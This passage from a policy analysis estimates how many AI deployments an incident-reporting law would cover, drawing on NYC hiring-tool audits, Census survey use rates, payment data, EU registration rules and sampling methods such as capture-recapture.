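Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit instead of starting with a list of employers. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest US companies by revenue), while an industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies used software in hiring. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the law doesn't cover software that only stores applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

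The 44 reports also can't be converted into a number of employers, because many employers could rely on one vendor's audit. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) mentions audits from several companies, including Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software. If the CV tool's vendor commissioned one audit and 100 of its customers relied on it, a search for reports might find one document, and a search of employers' websites might find 100 links to it.

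#### Three explanations for the same result

Low use of hiring tools could explain why so few employers posted audits. Some employers may have stopped using the tools because of the law. Columbia News Service reports that some New York employers avoided them, although the city wasn't enforcing the law at the time. A use rate measured before such a law takes effect could therefore overstate use afterwards.

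Many employers could also use hiring tools that the law doesn't cover. Its definition includes tools based on statistical modelling and data analytics as well as machine learning. But the final law covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions, whereas the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Under the regulations reprinted in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

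Two employers can therefore use the same CV tool in the same city and have different duties. An employer that interviews whoever the tool ranks highest needs an audit, but one that gives the ranking the same weight as a recruiter's own reading of the CV does not. The in-scope share, s, depends here on how managers make decisions, which neither the vendor nor an outside researcher can easily see.

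Finally, employers could be breaking the law. The law doesn't require them to register their tools with the city, so outsiders can't distinguish an employer that wrongly decides its tool is out of scope from one that has no tool. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit isn't evidence of a violation.

The invented percentages below show how each explanation could produce the 18 employers with audits that the students found.

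| | Little use | Narrow definition | Non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that use hiring tools | 6% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those whose use the law covers | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Share of covered employers that post an audit | 85% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Employers with a posted audit, out of 391 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Covered employers without one | 3 | 3 | 193 |

If the city learned that 60% of employers used hiring tools, it could rule out the first column. It would still have to know how employers use the tools' output to tell whether three employers or 193 were breaking the law. The students may also have missed some audits, since *Null Compliance* found that the published information was often hard for applicants to find and use.

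The BTOS rate would be even less helpful, because it covers AI in any business function. Multiplying the latest rate, 25.0%, by the roughly 18% of AI users estimated earlier to use AI in human resources gives 4.5% of firms. It is a coincidence that this is almost the same as the 4.6% of employers that had posted audits, and the match doesn't show that nearly every covered employer was complying. The two figures are more than two years apart, the typical firm in BTOS has fewer than five employees and rarely hires anyone, and much of the AI in human resources is chatbots that the law doesn't cover.

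#### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised complaint handling and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

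This is the best evidence that non-compliance explains some of the missing audits. The department's and the auditors' counts of violations differed by a factor of 17, although the AI use was the same. The number of violations an authority records can therefore depend more on how it looks for them than on how many there are.

The 17 instances were only potential violations, and one company could account for several of them, for example by posting neither an audit nor a notice. They therefore don't show that 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, were breaking the law. Applying 53% to all employers in New York would also require the 32 companies to be a representative sample, and companies chosen for a compliance check may well not be.

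The posted audits could also make the tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all those in *Null Compliance* had impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often, and lawyers often treat a value below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. If the same happened under an incident-reporting law, the most harmful deployments would be the most likely to go unreported.

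The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study's researchers ask employers how much weight they give a tool's output, the city could begin to estimate how many audits it should have expected.

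## What range does the full calculation give?

If the United States had an incident-reporting law for the kinds of AI that the EU calls high-risk, it might cover roughly 500,000 deployments at private employers. Defensible inputs give anything from 75,000 to 4.8 million, and a version of the calculation that separates firms by size gives 186,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from m and s, so a more accurate use rate would narrow the range very little. The growth of E over a year is easier to estimate than its level, as long as the number of deployments per adopter doesn't change much.

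### Three cases

The formula uses N, the number of firms in the population that BTOS describes, which is about 5.8 million. The Census Bureau similarly reported about 5.9 million employer firms for 2021, and WIA Report's *Women Own One-Fifth of Employer Businesses in the United States* (2025) gives roughly the same number for 2022. Rounding N up to 6 million would raise each of the following results by 3%, which is very small compared with the other uncertainties.

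In the table, "measured" means somebody counted or surveyed the quantity, and "derived" means the value comes from a measurement plus at least one assumption.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (N) | 5.8 million (measured) | 5.8 million (measured) | 5.8 million (measured) |
| Use rate (p) | 13% (derived) | 18% (measured) | 33% (derived) |
| Deployments per adopter (m) | 2 (assumed) | 4 (derived) | 10 (assumed) |
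| In-scope share (s) | 5% (assumed) | 12% (derived) | 25% (measured, but for startups) |
| Covered deployments (E) | 75,000 | 501,000 | 4,785,000 |

The central use rate is the BTOS result for the winter of 2025–26. It falls to 13% if 12% of the firms that didn't respond use AI, and rises to 33% if the survey detects only half of AI users and 2% of non-users wrongly answer "yes".

The central value of m is the estimated number of business functions in which a current user has AI. The low value would suit a firm with a chatbot and one AI feature in its accounting software. The high value is close to 11, the average if deployments grow in proportion to staff.

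The values of s are the weakest inputs. The 5% is the bottom of the European Commission's 2021 range. The 12% is slightly above appliedAI's share after weighting by business function, and is probably too high for ordinary firms. The 25% comes from the appliedAI Institute and is a share of German startups, not of deployments. Replacing 12% with 5% in the central case would reduce E from 501,000 to 209,000.

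Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, explains why nobody has better values. A firm may have many AI applications, each with its own technology, source and objective, so a firm-level measure averages over all of them. Only four of the 44 recent studies in Castellacci's review record the objective of AI use, and an objective such as cutting costs is still much broader than a legal category like hiring.

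#### With the latest use rate

The use rate had reached 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied. Using that rate in the central case raises E by 39%, from 501,000 to 696,000. This assumes firms that adopted AI during 2026 have four deployments each, like the earlier adopters. If they have two each, E is about 599,000.

The low and high use rates also change. If nonrespondents still use AI at two thirds of the respondents' rate, the low rate becomes 17.5%, and the same survey errors as before make the high rate 48%. The full range is then about 100,000 to 6.9 million.

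Other sources would make p even higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's payment data, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms use AI. Neither figure is a good substitute for p, which has to describe millions of very small firms, but even if every firm used AI, the high case would only triple.

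### Where the 63-fold range comes from

The high case is about 63 times the low one. The high use rate is 2.54 times the low one, and the high values of m and s are each five times the low ones, so the whole range is 2.54 × 5 × 5. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the range between the factors:

ln 63.5 = ln 2.54 + ln 5 + ln 5

4.15 = 0.93 + 1.61 + 1.61

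The use rate therefore contributes 22% of the range, and m and s contribute 39% each. Changing one factor at a time in the central case shows the same thing in deployments:

| Factor changed | E at its low value | E at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate (p) | 362,000 | 919,000 |
| Deployments per adopter (m) | 251,000 | 1,253,000 |
| In-scope share (s) | 209,000 | 1,044,000 |

Sampling error is tiny by comparison. With 117,000 answers, a rate of 18% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring the survey's design and weights. That is about 6,000 deployments in the central case. If the weights doubled the variance, the margin would be 0.3 points.

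A regulator that can fund only one study should therefore not spend the money on a larger BTOS sample. Even if the Census Bureau knew the true use rate exactly, the range for E would still be 25-fold. Narrowing m from 2–10 to 3–6 would shrink the range just as much, and a few thousand detailed interviews at well-chosen firms might be enough to do that.

The range is wide enough to affect how many staff the authority would need. If one covered deployment in 1,000 led to a report each year, the authority would receive 75 reports in the low case, which one or two people could handle, and about 4,800 in the high case, which would require a department.

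### Three extremes at once

The low case is right only if p, m and s are all at the bottom of their ranges, and the high case only if all three are at the top. If each factor independently has a 5% chance of being below its low value, the chance that all three are that low is one in 8,000.

A more realistic range allows high and low values to offset each other. If each factor also has a 5% chance of being above its high value, and its logarithm follows a bell curve, the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

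√(0.93² + 1.61² + 1.61²) = 2.46

The corresponding range for E runs from about 180,000 to 2.1 million, which is 11.7-fold instead of 63-fold. This calculation relies on guesses that the chance of missing on each side is 5%. If it were 10%, the 90% range for E would be about 23-fold.

The factors aren't fully independent either. A high use rate probably goes with a low average m, because firms that use AI without reporting it tend to have few deployments. If they have one each, raising p from 18% to 33% increases the central estimate by 21% rather than 83%. Dividing a firm's uses into finer purposes also raises m but lowers s. Both relationships make the high case even less likely.

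A bell curve also can't describe a legal choice, such as whether general chatbots count as high-risk. If every chatbot counted, as in the earlier example where s was 64%, the central estimate would be 2.7 million and the full range would exceed a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the range is that wide. An authority should calculate E separately for each reading of the law instead of averaging the readings.

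### Separating firms by size

All three factors probably rise with firm size, so multiplying their simple averages biases the estimate. The table below applies the formula to each size class separately. The shares of firms come from Allen and the use rates from Willison, with 23% as an approximate average for the four smallest classes. The values of m and s are assumptions.

| Employees | Firms | Use rate | Deployments per adopter | In-scope share | Covered deployments |
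|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 5,510,000 | 23% | 2 | 2% | 51,000 |
| 50–99 | 151,000 | 27.9% | 5 | 4% | 8,000 |
| 100–249 | 87,000 | 33.5% | 12 | 6% | 21,000 |
| 250 or more | 52,000 | 40.7% | 50 | 10% | 106,000 |
| Total | 5,800,000 | | | | 186,000 |

Averaging deployments per adopter (m) and the in-scope share (s) over all firms and multiplying the results would give 79,000, less than half the total in the table. The correct averages are 3.1 for m and 4.5% for s. Firms with 250 or more employees have 57% of the covered deployments.

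The total of 186,000 is also far below the 696,000 in the central case with the latest use rate. Most of the difference comes from the in-scope share, s, which is 4.5% here rather than 12%. An authority that had to plan with one number would do better to start near 200,000 than near 700,000, since the lower share fits ordinary adopters better. But it shouldn't put much trust in that number, because the total would be 505,000 if large adopters had 200 deployments each instead of 50.

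### What cancels in a comparison

A regulator often needs to know which sector has more exposure, or how fast exposure is growing. Dividing one estimate by another removes any error that affects both equally:

E₁ ÷ E₂ = (N₁ ÷ N₂) × (p₁ ÷ p₂) × (m₁ ÷ m₂) × (s₁ ÷ s₂)

If m is the same in both estimates, it cancels when one is divided by the other, whether its true value is 2 or 10. The same is true of s. Some errors in p also cancel. If BTOS misses half of AI users in both years, and few non-users wrongly answer "yes", the estimated growth in the use rate is still about right.

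#### Between sectors

Comparing sectors by use rate assumes that their adopters have the same number of deployments each (m) and the same share in scope (s), which is often false. In May 2026 the use rate was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, a ratio of 2.4. But a bank may run dozens of models, including credit scoring, while a shop may have only a chatbot. If finance adopters have three times as many deployments as retail adopters and twice the share in scope, finance has over 14 times as many in-scope deployments per firm.

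The ratio of finance's use rate to retail's, 2.4, is also uncertain. The Economic Innovation Group puts the standard errors of sector rates at about 1 to 3 percentage points. If the standard errors are two points for finance and one for retail, the 95% range for the ratio is about 2.0 to 2.9.

Changes in the question's wording can affect it even more. In August 2025, under the old question, the information sector's use rate was roughly ten times that of accommodation and food services, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Allen's rates for the end of 2025, under the broader question, are 37% and 8%, a ratio of 4.6. The gap is very unlikely to have narrowed that much in a few months, so most of the change probably comes from the wording.

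Sector comparisons work best where firms use AI for similar purposes. Kent Applied reports that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other ambulatory care. Assuming that m and s are equal across these two groups might be reasonable for a law on hiring tools, but not for one on diagnostic software.

#### Over time

Comparing over time is safer because each sector's m and s only have to stay constant, not match another sector's. The table averages Kent Applied's figures over successive groups of six rounds. The dates are the last days of the periods the questions covered.

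| Rounds | Average use rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 8 February to 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | +1.0 |
| 3 May to 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | +1.9 |
| 26 July to 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | +2.5 |

The use rate rose by 30% in the 36 weeks between the first group and the last. Each group has about 120,000 answers, so the true increase is between 28% and 32%, allowing for sampling error. All 24 rounds used the same wording.

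Most of the growth in these figures probably reflects adoption, or at least a greater willingness to report it, rather than the U.S. Census Bureau's switch to a new yearly sample. The Bureau finished collecting answers from the old sample on 26 July 2026, so the last group in the table comes entirely from the new one. The rate did not jump at the changeover, going from 21.5% in the last round from the old sample to 21.8% in the first round from the new one. The average rose slightly faster afterwards, by 2.5 points instead of 1.9, but if it had risen by 1.9 points again, the increase over the whole period would still have been 27%.

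The estimate of one sector's growth relative to the rest of the economy is even more reliable. The average use rate in health care and social assistance rose from 20.7% in the first six rounds to 25.0% in the last six, an increase of 21%, compared with 30% for all businesses. A hospital may have many more deployments than the average adopter, but this difference cancels if it was the same in both periods. A change in m that affected every sector equally, such as a new feature in a widely used chatbot, also cancels. Single rounds are too noisy for this comparison. The health care rate went from 24.8% to 27.6% and back to 24.6% in three successive rounds, the last of which used the new wording.

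### Is the number of deployments per adopter stable?

A trend in p measures the trend in E only if m and s stay roughly constant, and there is good reason to doubt that m will. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI little or not at all. Firms that already use AI a little can add many uses without changing their BTOS answer.

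A firm can easily find new uses for a general chatbot without changing its survey answer. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles and tasks up to March 2026. They found active use across job functions and levels of seniority, and wide differences in how quickly and broadly firms adopt. If a firm buys the chatbot for its marketing staff and later lets its recruiters rank applicants with it, the firm has added a deployment that the regime would cover, but it answers "yes" to the survey both before and after.

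Agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, could have a larger effect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes AI use shifting from generating content to agents that work across several systems, and from supporting functions to more central activities. An agent that first schedules interviews and later decides whom to invite would raise s as well as m. The report also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Among organisations like these, p can barely grow, so nearly all further growth in E has to come from m and s.

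Vendors can raise m for many firms at once. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into its operating software in 2024 and offered ready-to-use applications to every firm on it. Using the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6% among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, so they had a strong incentive to switch it on. If an American HR platform did the same with applicant ranking, thousands of employers could gain a covered deployment within weeks. Employers that already used a chatbot would already count as AI users, so their new deployments would not change the use rate.

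New adopters have the opposite effect because they probably start with fewer deployments than established users. In the examples below, 18 of 100 firms begin with four deployments each, or 72 in total.

| What happens next | Use rate | Deployments | Growth in deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven firms adopt AI, with four deployments each | 25% | 100 | 39% |
| Seven firms adopt AI, with two each | 25% | 86 | 19% |
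| Seven firms adopt AI, with two each, and the old users add two each | 25% | 122 | 69% |
| Nobody adopts AI, and the old users add two each | 18% | 108 | 50% |

The use rate grows by 39% in each of the first three rows, while deployments grow by 19% to 69%. Estimating the growth in deployments from the use rate could therefore be seriously wrong for an authority that wants to know whether a 50% rise in incident reports means AI has become more dangerous. This error is still much smaller than the uncertainty about the level of E, since the largest of the three totals is only 1.4 times the smallest. The last row is more worrying, because an authority that watched only the use rate would wrongly conclude that exposure hadn't changed.

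Growth in AI use also differs between small and large firms. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. In Willison's averages, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% to 40.7% during 2026, a relative increase of 36%, while the rate for all firms increased by 30%. If large firms hold most covered deployments, E grew a little faster than the national use rate, even if m stayed constant in each size class. Calculating the trend separately for each size class corrects for this.

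The Bureau could test whether m is stable by repeating its question about 15 business functions every winter. If the share of adopters using AI in three or fewer functions fell from the 57% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* to 40% while the use rate stayed at 25%, the authority would have good evidence that exposure had grown.

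## Would other sources count deployments better?

Most of the uncertainty about E comes from deployments per adopter and the in-scope share, so a source that counted covered deployments directly would help more than a more accurate use rate. No public source does this for private firms yet. AI vendors could come closest because they know who their customers are, but they rarely publish the numbers.

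A regulator can judge each source by whether it counts deployments, whether it detects embedded AI, whom it leaves out and whether it exists yet:

| Source | Counts deployments? | Detects embedded AI? | Leaves out | Exists in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Only those of public bodies | Yes, if the vendor registers it | Private users, regulated products | Duties take practical effect in December 2027 |
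| Mandatory inventories | Yes | If staff recognise it | Nearly all private firms | For US federal agencies |
| Payment records | No | Rarely | Free tools, firms outside the payment service | Yes |
| Vendors' customer counts | Roughly | Yes | Systems that firms build themselves | Seldom published |
| Usage telemetry | If the logs show the purpose | Yes, if the vendor logs it | Software that sends no data back | Mostly private |

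### A register of systems

Before a provider sells a high-risk system with a use listed in Annex III, it must register itself and the system in an EU database, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. The CV tool would therefore have one entry, however many employers use it. Public bodies must also register their use of a system, but private deployers don't have to. If 40 of the tool's 500 customers are public bodies, the database will list the system and those 40 uses but omit the other 460 deployments.

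A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces would let other deployers register voluntarily, but few have an obvious reason to. The text on the European Commission's *Article 71* page also provides only for public bodies, and those acting for them, to enter deployers' data. The database also excludes AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Countries keep their own registers for critical infrastructure. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

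The database should cover embedded AI well. For example, the vendor of a hiring platform has to register its ranking feature even if no customer thinks of the platform as AI.

The European Union's 2026 regulation still requires providers to register systems that have a listed use but that they consider low-risk. The Commission's proposal to end this requirement failed, the law firm Lewis Silkin reports. The registration form no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of member states where the system is available. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but without the list of countries they can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the system in their territory.

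Keeping these entries will show regulators how often providers claim the exemption, which no business survey measures. If providers register 300 hiring products as high-risk and 200 as exempt, they are claiming the exemption for 40% of registered hiring products. To turn this into a share of deployments, regulators would still need the number of customers for each product.

Like Article 73, the registration duty appears to cover no systems until 2 December 2027. The database will also start nearly empty because systems already on the market are exempt, but those systems don't yet count towards E either. An authority could use the database as a list of vendors and ask each one how many customers it has.

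### Inventories required by law

A law could instead require every organisation to list its own AI systems, as US federal agencies must. Such lists would count deployments directly if they used the regulator's definition of a deployment. But in December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the lists of 15 out of 20 agencies. In a separate audit, it found that one of the two cybersecurity systems on the Department of Homeland Security's list wasn't AI.

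These findings mostly concern systems that agencies had listed. An auditor can find an omitted system only by looking elsewhere, such as in contracts or staff interviews. We therefore can't infer from the 15 agencies what share of federal AI is missing, and multiplying the federal total by 20/15 would not be a valid correction.

Private firms would probably omit more. A company that lists a CV-ranking tool may then have to get it audited, and New York's experience suggests that many employers will conclude their tools are out of scope. Like a survey, an inventory also misses a product if nobody in the firm knows it contains AI. But an inspector can check an inventory's entries because they name specific systems, which a "yes" in BTOS does not.

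### Payment records

The expense-software company Ramp publishes a monthly index of AI adoption based on card payments, invoices and bank transfers by more than 85,000 US businesses. Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchant names and line items on receipts and bills. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product or service.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp's rate of AI use was 56.8% in October 2026. The BTOS rate for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%, less than half that. Ramp's figure is a share of its own customers, not of "all businesses" as the FRED Blog summary describes it.

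Firm size doesn't explain the gap. Ramp's September rate for small businesses was 50.0%, higher than the 40.7% BTOS found among firms with 250 or more employees. Ramp's customers must differ from other businesses of the same size, and Ramp acknowledges they are faster-growing and more "tech-forward" than the average US firm. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study of Ramp data, calls them a "selected, business-spend-active firm population". Ramp presents this as an advantage because its customers show where other businesses are heading. Even if they do, an authority planning next year's inspections needs to know about businesses as they are now.

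Ramp's index and the BTOS also define adoption differently. One employee's forgotten subscription makes a firm an adopter in Ramp's index, but the BTOS would count the firm only if the respondent considered that subscription business use in the last two weeks. For their study of jobs, Kharazian and colleagues required at least $100 of AI spending in each of three consecutive months, to exclude one-off experiments.

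The differences between sectors also vary between the two sources. Finance's adoption rate was 1.5 times retail's in Ramp's September data and 2.4 times retail's in BTOS in May. Health care is well below average in Ramp's data (42.5% against 55.9%) but slightly above average in recent BTOS rounds. Ramp would miss AI built into medical software, which could explain part of the health care difference, but so could the kind of clinic that signs up with Ramp.

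#### AI that leaves no separate payment

Payment data don't capture embedded AI well. The FRED Blog warns that Ramp's series don't reflect free tools or AI features built into other software. Ramp says it probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini as part of their office software. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which uses the bank's own payment data, has the same limitation.

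Kharazian and colleagues describe a classification that covers language models, computing power for AI, coding agents, image generators and AI research software. It would probably not count an employer's payment to a hiring platform, even though the platform's CV-ranking tool is the one use that a law on hiring would cover.

Spending is also a poor guide to the amount of use. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, businesses using Ramp's tool for tracking AI bills spent 8.9% more on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, but bought 37.1% more of them because prices fell. Spending is also concentrated. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department in October. A regulator that allocated inspectors by spending would send most of them to software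 companies, where they would find a lot of AI-written code but few CV tools.

Ramp's new departmental data could be more useful if the company also published the share of firms whose personnel departments pay for AI. This share would still omit bundled AI features, but it would come closer to measuring the uses that employment rules cover.

Ramp has a commercial interest in its index, which draws attention to the payment service it sells and from which the data come. It has also repeatedly criticised the Census Bureau's estimates. Its numbers may still be right, and it explains its method and publishes rates by firm size and sector so that others can reweight them. But outsiders can't check how it classifies individual payments, and reweighting can't correct for types of firms that are missing from its customer base.

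### What vendors know

A vendor usually knows how many organisations have a licence for its product and, if it hosts the software, how often each one uses a feature. For example, Young describes Microsoft's analytics for its Copilot assistant, which sort employees into five groups by their use over 12 weeks. A "habitual" user is active in at least nine of those weeks. Salesforce offers similar statistics for its AI agents. These reports are for the companies that buy the software, and regulators have no general access to them. They also measure activity rather than purpose, so a recruiter who asks Copilot to rank applicants would look much like one who asks it to polish a job advertisement.

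Telemetry works better for a feature with a single purpose. If the platform records each time it ranks a list of applicants, the vendor can count the employers that used the feature last month and leave out those that bought the platform only for payroll. The vendor could also count the rankings, which would come closer to the number of decisions that Santoro wants as a denominator.

Publicly available sales data don't count deployments. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) uses payments that the payment company Stripe processed for nearly 20,000 businesses whose core product depends on AI. Their combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, while revenue at the typical business rose by 41%. The index tracks revenue rather than customer numbers, and it would exclude an ordinary HR platform that added AI to its product.

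The EU's rules on monitoring products after sale could be used to collect customer counts. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included a field for the number of organisations in each country that had the high-risk feature switched on, authorities could add up the figures. Providers might resist, since customer numbers are commercially sensitive and the template is voluntary. Authorities could offer to publish only totals for each type of product.

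Adding up vendors' counts can give the wrong total. If the CV tool's maker sells through an HR platform, both companies may count the same employer. A customer that uses a product for two purposes should count as two deployments. Systems that banks or hospitals build for themselves have no outside vendor, so the authority would have to ask those organisations about them.

### Checking a survey with a few hundred inventories

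An authority without access to vendors' data could use two-phase sampling, which combines a large, cheap survey with a small, expensive one. In the first phase, many firms answer a short question about AI. In the second, investigators make a full inventory of the software at a random subsample of firms from each answer group ("yes", "no" and "do not know"). Without the firms that said "no", investigators could not estimate how many AI users the survey missed.

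Suppose 10,000 firms answer the survey in about the same proportions as BTOS respondents did in late 2025, and investigators visit 500 of them. The results of the visits are invented.

| Survey answer | Firms | Visited | Found to use AI | Estimated users | Deployments per user | Estimated deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,800 | 200 | 192 | 1,728 | 4 | 6,912 |
| Do not know | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
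| No | 7,200 | 200 | 24 | 864 | 1.5 | 1,296 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 246 | 2,892 | 3.5 | 10,008 |

The investigators found AI at 12% of the firms that had said "no", which gives 864 users when applied to all 7,200 such firms. The true use rate is about 28.9%, not 18%. The survey's sensitivity is 0.60 (1,728 of 2,892 users), and its specificity is 0.99.

Among the firms visited, 192 of the 246 users had said "yes", an unweighted sensitivity of 0.78. This figure is too high because investigators visited one in nine of the "yes" firms but only one in 36 of the "no" firms.

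The visits also give m, which is 10,008 ÷ 2,892, or about 3.5. An analyst who interviewed only the firms that said "yes" would have got 4. If investigators also note which systems the law covers, they can count the covered deployments directly, without estimating s separately.

The 90% margin of error for the use rate is about 2.9 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the "no" group. Visiting about 370 "no" firms, 75 "do not know" firms and 55 "yes" firms would reduce the margin to 2.3 points, but the estimate of m would then depend heavily on the 55 "yes" firms. A regulator more interested in deployments should keep more "yes" firms in the sample and visit large employers at a higher rate than small ones.

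If each visit took two working days, 500 visits would take one person about four and a half years, so a small team could do them within a year. Getting permission would be harder. A firm that answers a two-minute questionnaire may still refuse to show investigators its contracts, especially if they work for the regulator. The Census Bureau would be better suited to run the visits, because federal law forbids it from sharing a firm's answers with enforcement agencies.

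Two-phase sampling doesn't fix the survey's low response rate, since the investigators start from firms that answered. They could add a fourth group, made up of firms that didn't answer. Even visiting a few dozen of them would provide the first direct evidence on whether they use less AI than the firms that answered.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. With two incomplete lists of deployments, the formula is:

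D = (a × b) ÷ c

Here D is the total number of deployments, a and b are the numbers on the two lists, and c is the number on both. Suppose a city wants to count employers' CV-ranking tools. Vendors name 300 deployments, job applicants report 200, and 60 are on both lists. The vendors' list includes 60 of the applicants' 200, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all deployments, the total would be 300 ÷ 0.3, or 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different deployments, so 560 would be on neither.

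The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a deployment more or less likely to be on the other. Large employers would often break this assumption, because they buy from well-known vendors and also have many applicants who might report them. Suppose there are really 1,000 deployments, 200 at large employers and 800 at small ones, and each list independently finds 60% of the large employers' and 10% of the small employers':

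| | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employers | 120 | 120 | 72 | 200 |
| Small employers | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| Both groups combined | 200 | 200 | 80 | 500 |

The combined estimate is half the true number, but estimating each group separately gives the right answer. In practice, the estimate for small employers would be very unreliable because it depends on an overlap of eight.

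Lists can also overlap too little. A list of vendors' customers and a list of systems that employers built themselves would share almost no entries, so the formula would greatly overestimate the total. Missed matches also raise the estimate. In the city's example, if clerks missed 15 of the 60 matches because companies trade under several names, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333.

Some deployments, such as a ranking feature that the vendor doesn't disclose and applicants don't notice, may have no chance of appearing on either list. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many of these there are. A third list would help an analyst test whether the lists are related, but it wouldn't reveal systems that couldn't appear on any of the three.

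The method might work best for checking mandatory inventories. A government could compare an agency's AI inventory with its purchasing records, look up which purchased products contain AI, and estimate how many systems both lists miss. Ramp's published data wouldn't work as a second list because they are anonymous totals that nobody can match to individual employers.

### Four questions worth adding

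Surveys will remain necessary where vendors don't share data. The revisions to BTOS proposed in 2026 don't appear to include a count of systems. These four questions would do more for an estimate of E:

1. In the last two weeks, did this business use any software or online service that scored people, ranked them or recommended a decision about them, such as job applicants, employees, borrowers or patients?
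2. Which decisions did it help with? (Separate answers for hiring, managing workers, credit, insurance, housing, health care and education.)
3. About how many different products or services did the business use for each kind of decision?
4. What is the name of the main product or service for each?

The first question doesn't mention AI, so that it also catches embedded systems. It would produce some false positives, such as a spreadsheet that adds up interview scores. The regulator could remove many of these by asking vendors which of the products named in the fourth question contain AI. The product names would also link the survey to the EU database and to vendors' customer counts. The second and third questions approximate the number of covered deployments per firm. All four would miss safety systems, such as those that control a power grid, so a law covering those would need another question.

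A question about spending would be less useful for counting deployments. In *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed asking firms, in a different Census survey, for their total spending on AI software and services. It wanted to measure how heavily firms invest in AI, and the question suits that purpose. But it acknowledged that separating AI from other software may become harder as vendors add machine learning to existing products. An invoice for a hiring platform, for example, seldom gives a separate price for ranking applicants. The foundation also suggested asking firms to list the types of AI software they bought, which is closer to the fourth question above.

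#### The cost in length and response

The foundation argued that follow-up questions add little burden if firms skip those that don't apply and only some firms receive them. The arithmetic supports this for the average firm. If 15% answer "yes" to the first question, the four questions add an average of 1 + 3 × 0.15, or 1.45, questions per firm. But the extra work falls mainly on large firms with many systems, whose answers matter most for E. These firms have already told the Bureau that supplying more contacts would be a burden.

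If the response rate fell from 10% to 9%, the standard error would rise by only about 5%. A change in who answers would distort the estimate more. Suppose 15 of 100 respondents use such software, and three of those 15 abandon the questionnaire when they see the follow-ups. If the Bureau discarded their answers, the measured rate would be 12 out of 97, or 12.4%, instead of 15%. Firms that receive the survey every 12 weeks might also learn that answering "no" makes it shorter.

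The Bureau could limit both effects by placing the questions at the end and asking each panel only once a year. It could give the questions to a random half of each panel, then compare the two halves' completion rates and, 12 weeks later, their answers to the regular AI question. At late-2025 response levels, this would produce about 60,000 answers a year, including about 1,300 from firms with 250 or more employees.
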